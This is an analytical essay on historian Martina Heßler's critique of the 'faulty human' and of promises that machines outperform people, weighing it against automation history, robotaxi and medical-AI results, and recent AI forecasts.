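# Martina Heßler on AI promises, machine superiority and human error

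## Martina Heßler's work and the idea of the faulty human

Martina Heßler is a German historian of technology who studies how people have compared themselves with machines. Her central argument is that engineers, entrepreneurs and journalists habitually describe people as faulty and machines as perfect, and then recommend the machine as the remedy. She traces this habit back about 200 years and finds it in what companies and commentators now promise about artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots such as ChatGPT.

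Heßler held a chair in cultural history and the history of technology at the Hochschule für Gestaltung, a design college in Offenbach, from 2006. In 2010 she moved to the university of the German armed forces in Hamburg, and since February 2019 she has been professor of the history of technology at TU Darmstadt, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's short biography, *Kurzbiografie Prof. Dr. Martina Heßler* (2019). She published a cultural history of technology in 2012 and has also worked on design, car-manufacturing cities and the history of emotions. Her department remains interested in breakdown, and in September 2026 it invited papers for a conference planned for March 2027 on technology that does not work, according to TU Darmstadt's *News from the section "History of Technology"*.

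Her commentary on people and machines is spread over several kinds of source:

- November 2015, magazine essay. "Recht unzureichend konstruiert" ("Rather inadequately constructed") opened the theme section of Wespennest's *Mensch und Maschine* (2015), an issue of an Austrian literary magazine.
- Summer 2019, talk. She spoke in a lecture series on AI at KIT.
- March 2022, talk. Heßler (2022), in *Flawed Humans, or What Makes Technology Better than Humans*, presented the argument to historians in London. The lecture came out as a podcast that November.
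- 2023, scholarly article. "Faulty constructions" appeared in *Faktor Mensch*, a yearbook of the philosophy of technology that Alpsancar, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) edited.
- February 2025, book. Heßler's *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* (2025), or "Sisyphus in the Engine Room", is the fullest statement of her position.
- 2025 or later, interview. The journalist Armin Scharf questioned her for the magazine of the German Design Council (Scharf, *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*).

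It is hard to find essays or broadcasts from 2023 to 2026 in which Heßler discusses ChatGPT by name. It comes up once in the interview, when she tells Scharf that a small note asking users to double-check everything is not enough. She goes further in the book, explaining how chatbots and language models work and then discussing their bias and invented answers, according to the reviewer in the Goethe-Institut's *Is Digital Better?*. Most of her work on current AI was therefore published by early 2025, and many of the systems now in use are newer.

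### The figure of the faulty human

Heßler studies what she calls the figure of the faulty human. It pairs people who look defective with the supposedly perfect machine that makes them look that way. She prefers the word "figure" because it refers to a way people think about and relate to machines and themselves, rather than a description of what people are like.

Heßler argues that something is an error only relative to a standard of what is right, and that somebody has to set that standard. Once the machine becomes the standard, traits that had been unproblematic or even unnoticed come to count as faults. Her examples, in the yearbook of Alpsancar and colleagues, are irregularity, slowness, inattention and fatigue.

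In her essay for Wespennest, Heßler points out that people were measured against other standards before machines. The Bible compares them with God, while the philosophers Johann Gottfried Herder, in the late 18th century, and Arnold Gehlen, in the 20th, compared them with animals. German philosophers call the human being, naked and without instincts, a *Mängelwesen*, or deficient being. In this view, the deficiency is also what raises people above every other creature, because they develop language, reason and culture to make up for their lack of instincts, and build aeroplanes because they cannot fly. The comparison with machines puts that special position in doubt, since people now fall short of something they made themselves.

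Heßler treats the faulty human and the deficient being as related ideas, though she does not derive one from the other. Both include the promise that technology will make up for what people lack. Philosophers developed the idea of the deficient being, whereas mainly engineers, technicians and entrepreneurs described and defined the faulty human, as she argues in the yearbook of Alpsancar and colleagues. In the abstract of her London lecture, Heßler also rejects the premise that people are deficient by nature and asks how particular settings, such as work, mobility, love and decision-making, made them appear so.

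The philosopher Günther Anders is central to Heßler's account. In the 1950s he called the human being a "faulty construction" in a world of machines and coined the term "Promethean shame" for the embarrassment people feel before the things they have made. He gave the example of General MacArthur, whose decisions in the Korean War, according to Anders, had passed to an "electric brain" because a computer was considered objective and a general was not. Heßler treats Anders both as an indispensable inspiration and as a historical source whose diagnoses are part of the history she is telling.

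### *Sisyphus in the Engine Room*

Heßler writes that the book began with her astonishment, less at human failings than at the number of promises that machines would do away with them. She asks how the figure of the faulty human could become so powerful, and what "better" meant each time someone promised a better world with the help of machines. Her first chapter compares the figure with rival concepts and older ideas of human imperfection, such as sin and error, and the other three chapters cover its history.

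Traces of the figure go back to the early modern period, but it took hold in the early 19th century. Its obvious birthplace is the factory, where the engineer Franz Reuleaux, whom Heßler quotes in Wespennest, watched workers lose their skill as the machine took their place almost entirely. In the second chapter of the book, she also finds the same argument well beyond the factory, in calculating machines meant to replace irrational decision-makers, complaints about chaotic drivers, hopes for dependable machine companions and the lie detector. These cases share the ideal of the mechanical machine, which follows rules, behaves predictably and so stands for order, stability and reliability. The third chapter covers the problems this ideal caused. People who bring in machines to remove errors have to deal with the new errors that follow, often by adding more machines, and this is the labour of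 her Sisyphus. The engine room is her metaphor for a way of life that depends on working technology, so everybody is in it. The chapter also covers human factors research, which arose in the United States during the Second World War. Its researchers still regarded people as a problem, but they also saw that machines had become too complex for their operators and that designers would have to scale the machines back. From then on, error could lie in the fit between people and machines.

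The fourth chapter starts in the 1970s, when machine errors became a public topic. Heßler tells Scharf that software always has flaws, and she cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who showed in 1984 that many small faults in large technical systems can combine into an accident. People lost faith in the infallible machine, and for a time the idea of the faulty human also became less prominent. People now appeared as the heroes who fixed the machine, or as its minders. In her account, AI is even further from the mechanical ideal, because people cannot predict its behaviour and do not always recognise its mistakes (hence her call for "error literacy"). The chapter closes with people whose implants fail inside their bodies. The figure of the faulty human nevertheless returned, and Heßler calls it a figure of yesterday that is ripe for history but not yet history. Since the promise of perfection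 survived fifty years of crashes and bugs, ignorance of machine error alone cannot explain why people keep repeating it.

Her conclusion is milder than the title suggests. She finds neither people nor machines perfect, but thinks that together they manage a complex world well enough. She calls the result "okay" in a passage quoted by the Goethe-Institut's reviewer. She is more demanding in the interview with Scharf, where she says that Sisyphus might leave the stone where it is. She means that people could pause and look for simpler solutions, or for ones that need no technology.

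Heßler often writes of "the modern West", but her book concentrates on Germany, with some attention to the English-speaking world. She acknowledges that looking even at other European countries would probably change the story. She also passes over differences between periods such as the Empire and National Socialism to trace long continuities, and gives most weight to the years since 1950. She does not count errors, and a notice in the *Besprechungsteil* (2025), the review section of the journal *Technikgeschichte*, notes that she is not writing a factual history of human faultiness and perfect machines.

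The jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize chose the book as one of its eight nominees for 2025. In *The nominees*, published by the German book trade association (Börsenverein), the jurors credit Heßler with debunking the myth of perfect technology. They highlight her contrast between the dream of machines that take over tedious and dangerous work and the reality that people spend ever more energy keeping control of them. They also read the book as a call to keep asking what ever-smarter machines are for. Buchkultur's *Shortlist 2026* (2025) lists the book among the five titles in the natural science and technology category of the Austrian science book of the year. A specialist jury draws up the shortlist, and the public then votes. Wissenschaftsbuch des Jahres' *Wissenschaftsbücher des Jahres gewählt!* (2026) announced in February that Susana Monsó's book on how animals understand death had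 won the category.

### Technological fix, solutionism and technochauvinism

Others objected to excessive faith in machines before Heßler did, and in her opening chapter she examines three existing terms for it.

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in the mid-1960s for an approach he recommended. He thought social, political and economic problems could be restated as technical ones and solved quickly and cheaply, while social scientists were still looking for causes. One of his proposals was to prevent race riots by supplying poorer districts with air conditioning and television sets. Critics soon used the term against this kind of thinking. Heßler notes that a less radical form of it became mainstream, and gives carbon dioxide storage as a current example.

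"Solutionism" was a critical term from the start. The writer Evgeny Morozov uses it for the urge to recast every complex situation as either a neat problem with a computable solution or a process that the right algorithm can optimise. Critics of Weinberg's technological fix can accept his account of the problem and still reject his remedy. Morozov goes further and denies that many of these problems are problems at all, because inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity may be virtues.

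The third term, "technochauvinism", comes from Meredith Broussard, a computer scientist and journalist. Technochauvinists believe that technology is always the better solution, that more computers make a better world, and that algorithms are neutral because they are mathematical. Heßler adopts the term because "chauvinism" describes how admirers of machines disparage people in order to elevate machines, while the other two terms describe what happens to problems. She stresses the contempt in this attitude and adds that it is self-contempt, since those who hold it are human too. She sees the faulty human as an expression of technochauvinist thinking, and her book is also a history of technochauvinism.

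Heßler thinks Morozov and Broussard are wrong about where and when the phenomenon began. They place it in recent decades and tie it to computers, data and the internet, and in part to the culture of Silicon Valley. Heßler grants that Silicon Valley offers striking examples, including a techno-optimist manifesto whose author knows of no problem that more technology could not solve. But she argues that locating the origin there leaves out much of the phenomenon's history and geography. Other historians have shown that by the end of the 19th century, the belief in technical solutions to social and political problems had become common sense. Heßler dates the habit of belittling people in comparison with machines even earlier, to about 200 years ago.

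Heßler is persuasive about the dates, and her largely German evidence helps because it shows the habit flourishing far from California. The evidence is weaker on descent, since the similarity between how German engineers and American software founders talk does not establish that the founders inherited the talk. They may have arrived at it independently, as Heßler says Weinberg, Morozov and Broussard each did with their three concepts.

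### How the comparison came to seem obvious

Heßler reports that listeners at her lectures often object that people really are imprecise, get tired, lie and break rules, and that machines do none of this. She does not deny that a pocket calculator is faster and more reliable than a person, but she does not want to measure again who is superior, because each new measurement reproduces the figure of the faulty human. She instead examines who made the comparison, how they argued for it, what they valued and what they wanted to achieve. On this view, the history of human faultiness explains how machines came to look like the solution, but faultiness itself does not explain why people need them.

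This sets her apart from the best-known defenders of human ability. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle argued in the 1970s and 1980s that computers lack something people have, and later critics have named intuition, consciousness, real emotion or creativity. Heßler thinks it is important to ask what to hand over to machines, especially given recent AI. But these critics still compare humans with machines and only reverse the ranking. Her own criticism is "immanent", meaning that she examines the figure of the faulty human from the inside, through its promises, consequences and contradictions.

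Heßler's early work gives a practical reason to prefer her approach. In her 2015 essay for Wespennest, she briefly reversed the comparison and imagined how machines would feel beside people, as a thought experiment to show how absurd the contest was. She observed that computers could already write business reports and simple sports stories, but only standardised, rule-bound texts. Language models have since made that observation obsolete without weakening her argument.

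Heßler's historical method cannot show whether a given system makes fewer mistakes than a nurse or a driver at a given task. That has to be tested, because how a belief arose does not settle whether it is true. But she can question the step from judging a machine better at one task to judging it better in general, and from there to deciding to use it. She tells Scharf that the claim that machines do things better rests on particular values, namely efficiency, productivity, precision and speed. She is content with these values for arithmetic, but she thinks people have yet to discuss properly whether to apply them when deciding if care homes need robots.

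## The promise that AI will be better than people

Heßler begins her book with a collection of recent promises about AI and robots, many of them about small things. A Japanese hotel owner called his reception robot's manners "unbeatable". The operator of a New York café where a robot serves the guests liked that it needs no breaks or toilet and can work 24 hours a day. The manufacturer added that nobody has to tip the robot, that it does not steal, and that its coffee is better because it calculates the brew perfectly. Another promise was that AI friends are always there for you and never in a bad mood.

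Other promises Heßler cites concern life and death. Chris Urmson, the former chief developer of Google's self-driving cars, called people the last "bug" in the system. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that drones would kill more humanely than people because they follow clearly defined rules and feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. A computer scientist recommended AI for medicine, arguing that people lost track of the data long ago and tire while making diagnoses, whereas AI is "neutral" and keeps a cool head. Some researchers have claimed that in science, too, human intuition and prejudice keep people from even finding the important questions.

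### The case for the machine

The promise has a more serious version than the coffee robot, and it does not need a perfect machine. Tired drivers kill people, vengeful soldiers shoot civilians and overworked doctors miss diseases. Training, rules and punishment have not ended any of this. If a machine can do the same job with fewer deaths, anyone who refuses to use it accepts preventable deaths and needs a good reason for doing so.

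In this form, Arkin's argument is stronger than it first sounds, because he only has to show that machines would follow a rule in situations where people often fail to, not that machines are compassionate. A soldier may know the laws of war and still break them after watching a friend die. A drone doesn't form friendships, so it would not have that motive.

Pride in human ability is not much of an objection either. Heßler quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who observed rather mockingly in the mid-20th century that people, including intellectuals, were unwilling to admit that humanity might have rivals in intelligence. She also recalls that when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people mourned the lost honour of humanity. Such hurt feelings are understandable, but they don't justify keeping a human driver when a machine would drive better.

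Some writers have taken the promise much further. The British scientist James Lovelock predicted a new age, the "Novacene", in which hyperintelligent AI would replace people as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He was sure it would understand the planet better than people do and therefore treat it better. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a postbiological world without people, and seems to have had few regrets about it. Heßler thinks such visions follow naturally from taking the smaller promises to their conclusion. If machines are superior in apparently every respect, a world of only machines would be the best one, since it would be free of errors.

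Heßler wonders whether everyone who talks like this is serious, and allows that some of it may be a thought experiment or come from a taste for the absurd. But the hope is old. According to a historical study she quotes, people in the late 19th century already saw technical change as something close to religious salvation.

### From a missing fault to a better world

All these promises follow the same steps. Somebody names a human failing, points out that the machine does not have it, and concludes that the world would be better with the machine. In an article published by Alpsancar and colleagues, Heßler finds the same reasoning in the United States after the Second World War. Scholars such as Herbert Simon and Herman Kahn developed what historians now call "Cold War rationality", which was meant to keep unpredictable people out of decisions that might lead to nuclear war. The argument was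 that computers might reason better because they followed rules, while people were emotional and inconsistent. Critics began to question this in the 1980s. Heßler sees Arkin's case for drones as a later example of the same argument.

The description of people is usually accurate, since they do tire and lose their tempers, and machines do neither. But the conclusion that machines are therefore better is weak, because lacking a fault is not the same as having a virtue. A drone that feels no anger also feels no pity, and it will apply a cruel rule just as it would a decent one. Whether it kills more humanely depends on who writes its rules and how well it distinguishes civilians from fighters. Similarly, a diagnostic system that never tires may still be biased.

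The inference is even weaker for AI friends, which supposedly also anticipate your every wish. These are the qualities of an excellent servant, but many people expect a friend to be tired sometimes, to want things too, and to tell them when they are wrong.

Lovelock must also assume that whoever understands the Earth better will treat it better. Knowledge doesn't guarantee this, since poachers can know a great deal about the elephants they kill. With Moravec, it is unclear who would be better off in a world without people. The novelist Daniel Kehlmann, whom Heßler also quotes, seems to have felt this difficulty. He listed mass murder, the ruined climate and poverty among the things people have brought into the world, and wrote that the idea of more reasonable successors could be reassuring, but he did not want to live in their world. His reluctance makes sense, because eliminating human error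 by eliminating people would leave none of them to benefit.

The philosopher Judith Butler objects to the very promise of salvation through AI. In Heßler's summary, Butler sees the expectations placed on AI as a return of human narcissism, in which people admire themselves in machines that imitate them, and calls it fascist to think that humanity fully develops only through AI. Heßler reports this charge without endorsing it, and it would be a harsh one to make against someone who merely likes a robot.

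### What "better" means

Heßler's own criticism starts with the values she finds behind the word "better", such as precision and speed. In her article in the yearbook of Alpsancar and colleagues, she shows where these standards came from. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the early 19th century, complained of human carelessness and of errors in even the most respected mathematical tables. Heـcited 500 errors in a single work, and another commentator counted 3,700 in forty tables. At about the same time, Andrew Ure, who championed the factory system, praised textile machinery for removing the "irregularities" of human work.

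Heßler points out that irregularity was not a fault in craft production and could even distinguish a product. It became a fault when people applied the norms of mechanised work to the worker. This makes the argument for machines circular. Engineers measure people by the qualities of machines, which almost guarantees that machines will do better, and then recommend machines to supply what people lack.

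Her two historical cases are less alike than she suggests. A wrong logarithm was a mistake before anyone built a calculating machine, and could have led a navigator to run aground, but uneven cloth became defective only when even cloth was the norm. It therefore helps to ask whether the standard behind any such promise existed before the machine did. Road injuries were bad long before anyone proposed a driverless car, whereas a waiter's need for the toilet looks like a defect only in comparison with a robot.

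For the same reason, precision, speed and efficiency do not cover all the promises Heßler reports. In her introduction, she adds safety and justice to what people have hoped to get from machines, and hardly anyone rejects those aims. Her criticism of "better" works well against the café owner, but Urmson and Arkin can answer that they want fewer deaths and fewer atrocities, and that these aims were not taken from standards for machines. The argument with them has to be about whether the machines achieve these aims, and with what drawbacks.

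### How the promise shapes design

Heßler thinks the many people who dismiss these promises as advertising or empty phrases underestimate them. The idea that machines are better than people seems trivial now, but it did not always. She argues that thoughtless repetition made it powerful, until machines regularly appeared to be the solution and people chose them.

Some years before the book, she had described one way this might happen. In *Society*, an interview filmed in March 2019 for Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, Helmrich asked her what drives technological change. She disliked the word "driver", which suggests that particular actors can be identified as responsible, and preferred to speak of conditions. One of these is people's image of themselves. Engineers have to divide tasks between the machine and the person, and they design with a certain kind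 of person in mind, often without spelling it out. An engineer who expects motorists to be inattentive may build a car that watches them or does without them, while one who expects them to be competent may concentrate on clear instruments and good brakes.

Users' images of themselves matter too. People who see themselves as in control of technology accept and use it accordingly, which in the longer run affects what companies develop. Heßler also warned Helmrich that design rarely produces the results its makers intended, because so many people take part in it. The engineer's picture of the faulty human therefore influences the product but does not determine it.

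Heßler gives a more recent example in her interview with Scharf, where she criticises autonomous delivery vehicles with blinking cartoon eyes. The designers presumably expect people to trust a machine more readily if it resembles a creature. Heßler thinks they should instead make it obvious that people are dealing with a machine, and that usability should mean more than making technology as simple and pleasant as possible.

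Images of people plausibly affect design in this way. Heßler's larger claim, that repetition turned machines into the default solution, is harder to establish. Several of the people she quotes had a product to sell or wanted to save on wages. A café owner may buy a robot because it is cheaper than staff at three in the morning, and only afterwards justify the purchase by citing his staff's flaws. The reviewer for the Goethe-Institut also notes that technology billionaires like the myth of infallible machines because it shows their products in the best light. Both explanations can be true, since a sales pitch works better if customers already half believe it. But showing that the belief itself made a difference would require cases in which people overlooked a good alternative to the machine. Heßler's history of driving comes closest to this.

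### Are machines not simply more reliable?

When listeners tell Heßler that machines really are more reliable, she replies that she questions the comparison itself and so will not repeat it. The listeners have a better point than this reply allows. Heßler does not deny that machines have particular advantages, and in 2019 she told Helmrich that expert systems that recognise diseases were among the many benefits of digital technology in medicine.

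This is a good answer to anyone who ranks machines above people in general, and it also deals with faults that the machine created, such as uneven cloth. It fails when the listener has a particular task in mind. Someone run over by a drowsy driver knows that the driver did something wrong without comparing the driver to a machine, and the only way to find out whether a machine might have avoided the accident is to measure again. Heßler came close to saying so in 2019, when she told Helmrich that one has to judge the consequences of technology by looking closely at what happens in many concrete cases.

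Heßler's history of driving adds a point that her listeners miss, which is that human reactions became too slow only once people drove fast cars on motorways. Her article in the yearbook of Alpsancar and colleagues draws on the magazine of the ADAC, the German motoring club, from the years when car ownership was spreading. One author in the magazine wrote that the car multiplied its owner's powers and turned plain "Müller" into "Müller 220". Yet this improved Müller proved unable to judge his speed or react in time, and in the early 1960s doctors argued that driving overtaxed the human body. Because the failing arises when a person drives a fast car, one can deal with it by changing the person, the car or the speed.

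The first of these remedies to be tried were rules, penalties and safer vehicles. Assistance systems that watched for drowsy drivers or strengthened the brakes followed in the 1970s and 1980s. People were already discussing automated driving, and in 1957 the ADAC's vice-president promised that it would guarantee precision and freedom from error. From the 1960s on, many experts rejected the simple view that human error was the main cause of accidents, yet Heßler still finds the idea of the faulty driver in current arguments for autonomous cars. Urmson's "last bug" is part of this tradition. The phrase makes replacing the driver sound like the only repair left, although a town could also lower its speed limits or run more buses.

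### Driverless cars and diagnosis

For most of this history, nobody could check whether driverless cars would be safer. Now Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of the Google project where Urmson worked, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By its own count, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

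This is a large difference in the outcome that matters most. Enthusiasts have promised safe automated driving since 1957, and on this measure the promise has come true. Heßler's history of such promises is therefore no longer a reason to doubt this one.

Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. As of November 18, its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same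 Day*, November 2026).

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash figures, because a count of injury crashes doesn't include cases where a car drives into a closed road and hurts nobody. But it refutes the idea that the driver is the last bug, since Waymo removed the driver and bugs remained. The public may reasonably care about some of these bugs even when nobody gets hurt, for example when a car drives past a police roadblock. Regulators and voters should decide how much of this to tolerate in exchange for fewer injuries, and they need the crash figures to decide well.

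The figures also compare Waymo's cars with people as they drive today. They do not show whether lower speed limits or better public transport would prevent as many injuries for less money, or how much car traffic a city should want. Heßler's suspicion of ready-made technical solutions is most useful for these questions. It gives no reason to prefer a human driver when the choice is only between a taxi with a driver and a driverless one.

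AI's lead over people is at least as striking in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The emergency cases probably matter more to most patients, who seldom have a disease unusual enough to appear in a medical journal.

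The computer scientist who praised AI's cool head has strong evidence on accuracy. But testing her claim that it is "neutral" requires comparing its mistakes across different groups of patients. Even a correct diagnosis leaves some questions open, such as whether a frail woman of 85 should have the operation that would normally follow. Her doctor can tell her the odds, but she has to decide what another year is worth to her and how much of it she is willing to spend in hospital.

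The reviewer for the Goethe-Institut admires the book's historical depth but finds the passages on current AI especially important, and concludes that the "sometimes hysterical" debate about AI goes back to an old faith in perfecting the world through machines. The reviewer quotes Heßler as saying that people again overload machines with expectations, which AI "cannot live up to". This is right about a world without errors but too sweeping for more modest expectations, such as fewer road injuries or more accurate diagnoses, some of which AI has met since the book came out.

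Care homes, Heßler's own example, are a harder case because people disagree about what a good result would be. A trial could measure falls, missed medicines and staff back injuries. If robots did well, a home would have good reason to let them lift residents and hand out pills. Whether they should also keep residents company depends on what the residents want, and some of that may look inefficient. For example, the best part of a man's day may be the twenty minutes a carer spends helping him dress, because he likes to talk about his late wife while he does up the buttons, but the carer would count as slow in any time-and-motion study.

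## The prediction that machines will replace people

People who think a machine does a job better than humans often expect it to take over the job. Since the Industrial Revolution, some have hoped for this and others have feared it. Heßler studied the dispute in several articles between 2014 and 2016, at least six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The articles deal with factory robots, early computers and the German plans for networked factories known as "Industrie 4.0", so they don't assess language models.

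One of her examples is an anecdote from 1956. Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, described a visit to Ford's automated model plant in Cleveland, where he saw very few workers. Henry Ford II asked him who he would collect his union dues from in future. Reuther asked in return who Ford would sell his cars to. In *Herausforderungen der Automatisierung* (2015), the introduction to a journal issue on automation, Heßler notes that a German newspaper retold the story in 2014 with an unnamed union leader in Reuther's place.

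### The same arguments since the 1950s

Heßler's essay on why these arguments persist appeared in 2016 in *Arbeit und Digitalisierung*, an issue of the German political journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* about work and digital technology. She concentrates on West Germany and finds that the arguments peaked twice, first in the 1950s, when computers were new and people called them "electronic brains", and again in the 1970s and 1980s, with industrial robots and microelectronics. She saw a third peak beginning with Industrie 4.0.

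In 1955, General Electric made an educational film called *This Is Automation*, in which the company promised cheap, good products, easier work, more free time and secure jobs. Companies and engineers repeated these promises for decades. Unions, sociologists and journalists mostly warned of lost jobs and lost skills.

According to Heßler, talk of "replacing people" covered several different ideas. Engineers and managers wanted to remove a source of error, an aim that reflected the figure of the faulty human. They also promised to free people from dull and heavy labour. Workers feared unemployment, and many people also feared becoming superfluous, because their jobs gave them their standing and sense of self.

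The philosopher Hannah Arendt in 1958, the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf in 1980 and the futurist Jeremy Rifkin in 1995 also warned that society would run out of work. Optimists answered with the "compensation thesis", which holds that new jobs always make up for those that disappear. Economists were already arguing about this thesis in the 19th century.

The optimists were right about overall employment, since the share of people in paid work rose. But Heßler does not dismiss the fears, because whole occupations disappeared and people whose skills did not suit the new jobs lost out. In her view, people who predicted the end of work mistook the decline of industrial labour for the decline of work in general. She prefers to speak of a transformation. She also thinks a society needs such debates to decide what it wants from technology, even if the arguments are familiar.

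Heßler makes no forecast of her own. At the end of the essay she observes that computers are taking over more and more tasks, but leaves open whether they will replace people, create new jobs for them or work alongside them. The essay therefore doesn't support the claim that AI will not take jobs.

### From replacement to liberation

In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen* (2015), Heßler examines the West German debate of the 1950s and 1960s, drawing mainly on the journal of the Association of German Engineers (VDI). Its contributors were frank at first, and one wrote in 1954 that a technical device could in principle replace a human being. The American automation expert John Diebold called people "rather inadequately constructed" for industrial tasks, a phrase Heßler used as the title of her *Wespennest* essay.

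From the mid-1950s, engineers spoke of liberation instead. Automation would release workers from the rhythm of the assembly line and turn them from servants of the machine into its masters. Siegfried Balke, the minister for atomic affairs, wrote that being lord over a fully automated plant gave real satisfaction. (He also remarked that speakers on festive occasions always assure their audience that the human being is at the centre of everything.)

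Heßler explains the change mainly as an attempt to justify automation. The press and the unions had portrayed the factory without people as a nightmare, and after the war and the atomic bomb, engineers felt accused. Her explanation is plausible, but engineers may also have found full automation harder than they had expected, in which case the new language was partly a more accurate description. Heßler quotes a speaker at a 1960 conference who said that the picture had shifted from full automation to "small automation".

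The unions did not oppose automation as such, but they wanted a say in pay, retraining and working hours, and some of their writers doubted the promised liberation. Journalists and sociologists described workers who sat at control panels, bored and tense, waiting for something to go wrong. Some plants let these workers play table tennis or keep fish. The trade unionist Günter Friedrichs conceded in 1968 that the promise of creative work held some truth in the long run, but he then quoted Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He expected some workers to move up and others to move down, and Heßler reports that early sociological studies of industry supported this view.

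This debate drew little on experience, because West German factories had not yet automated much. The country reached full employment in 1961, and in 1963 the union leader Ludwig Rosenberg warned that a labour shortage could temporarily hide the effects of automation. The absence of mass unemployment in those years is therefore weak evidence about how automation would later affect jobs.

### Volkswagen's Hall 54

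By the early 1980s, Volkswagen was complaining about wage costs and believed that its Japanese competitors were ahead because they used more robots. In 1983 it opened Hall 54 at Wolfsburg, where robots took over part of final assembly. Car makers worldwide had automated less than 5% of this stage on average, because it requires complicated movements and great precision. Volkswagen reached 25%. Heßler describes this in *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (2014).

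A mainframe computer controlled the line. The robots installed engines and gearboxes, bent brake pipes, screwed on exhausts, put in the spare wheel and shut the tailgate. The king and queen of Spain came to see them. Volkswagen's staff magazine announced that automatic assembly had reduced or even removed the sources of error, and in 1984 it called for a system that made no mistakes and monitored itself.

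Instead the lines kept stopping. The engineer in charge explained that the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and many of the parts that reached the hall did not. If a screw had a badly cut thread, the robot could not reject it and drove it in anyway. An automatic check turned on a red light and stopped the process, and a person had to find and fix the fault. Production engineers nicknamed the place "Hölle 54", or Hell 54.

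Volkswagen needed 85 operators to diagnose faults, each with a year and a half of extra training, and 130 people to maintain and repair the robots. Another 60 only inserted parts, which the works council disliked. Heßler argues that the robots could not make decisions based on experience. They followed fixed instructions, whereas a worker could notice something unusual, guess the cause and improvise. Hubert Dreyfus had long said that computers could not do this.

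Fiat and General Motors had similar disappointments, and managers began to praise people again. In 1991 the Volkswagen manager Carl Hahn put on dungarees for the press and had a young worker show him how to install cables.

The robots worked far worse than planned, but the number of workers in Hall 54 still fell from 5,000 to 4,000. Heßler also thinks that critics in the 1980s celebrated the robots' failures too much. Volkswagen gave up on full automation but kept automating where it seemed worthwhile. In June 2014 the company put the hall's automated share at about 30%, only slightly more than when it opened.

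The limit Heßler describes applied to the robots of that time. By 2014, she reports, developers had had some success with robots that recognised deviations and learned from them. Volkswagen's staff magazine had suggested in 1984 that a machine able to observe and react to its surroundings might exist in 20 years, which was a sound idea but too optimistic about the date.

### What failed predictions can prove

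Even if every past prediction of the end of work was wrong, it does not follow that the prediction is wrong about AI, though this is the lesson people usually draw from the history. If people raise the alarm at every new machine, the alarm is little evidence of whether any particular machine is harmful.

There is also a reason to think that generative AI is different. To automate a job in Hall 54, engineers had to turn what workers knew into explicit instructions, which was impossible for much of that knowledge. Language models avoid this step. As Robert Wright explains in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), nobody gives them a dictionary, and they learn to handle words by predicting the next one across large amounts of text. He quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". The sociologist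 Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen had already reported in 2016, in the same issue of Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte as Heßler's essay, that some authors expected machine learning to master the kind of experience that nobody can spell out.

This matters for the compensation thesis, since displaced workers could find new jobs partly because there was always work that machines could not do. If AI can learn the new work as quickly as people can, the past is less reassuring. The economists Ulf Rinne and Klaus F. Zimmermann, also writing in that issue, thought the safest occupations were those requiring creativity and social intelligence, such as architecture, medicine and teaching. Those occupations look less safe now that machines can write, draw and diagnose. Forecasters have therefore underestimated machines as well as overestimated them.

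Still, past failed predictions should make us suspicious of the inference that nobody will have a job because a machine can do one of its tasks. Rinne and Zimmermann cite a well-known estimate that 47% of American employees worked in occupations that machines might take over. When other researchers looked at the separate tasks within each job, they found that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. Most jobs are a mixture of tasks, and a machine that does half of them may leave a person busier with the other half. A forecaster who expects mass unemployment from AI has to explain why the remaining tasks will not keep people busy again, or why that will not be enough to prevent mass unemployment.

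A prediction can also fail because people listened to it. Unions that feared automation pressed for retraining and shorter hours. It is hard to know how much this helped, but where it did, the outcome does not show that the warning was mistaken.

### The evidence of 2026

The strongest recent evidence against dismissing AI forecasts as hype comes from the writer Benjamin Todd. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Heßler wrote in 2016 that what people promise or fear seldom happens exactly as they expect. Todd's result fits that, but most of the groups had expected too little progress, rather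 than too much as sceptics usually assume.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, though. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which was among the most dramatic, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned website that grades prominent claims. By August it had settled five and counted only one as correct. The failures include the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. But two of the four failures were about jobs, while Todd's evidence is mainly about what AI can do.

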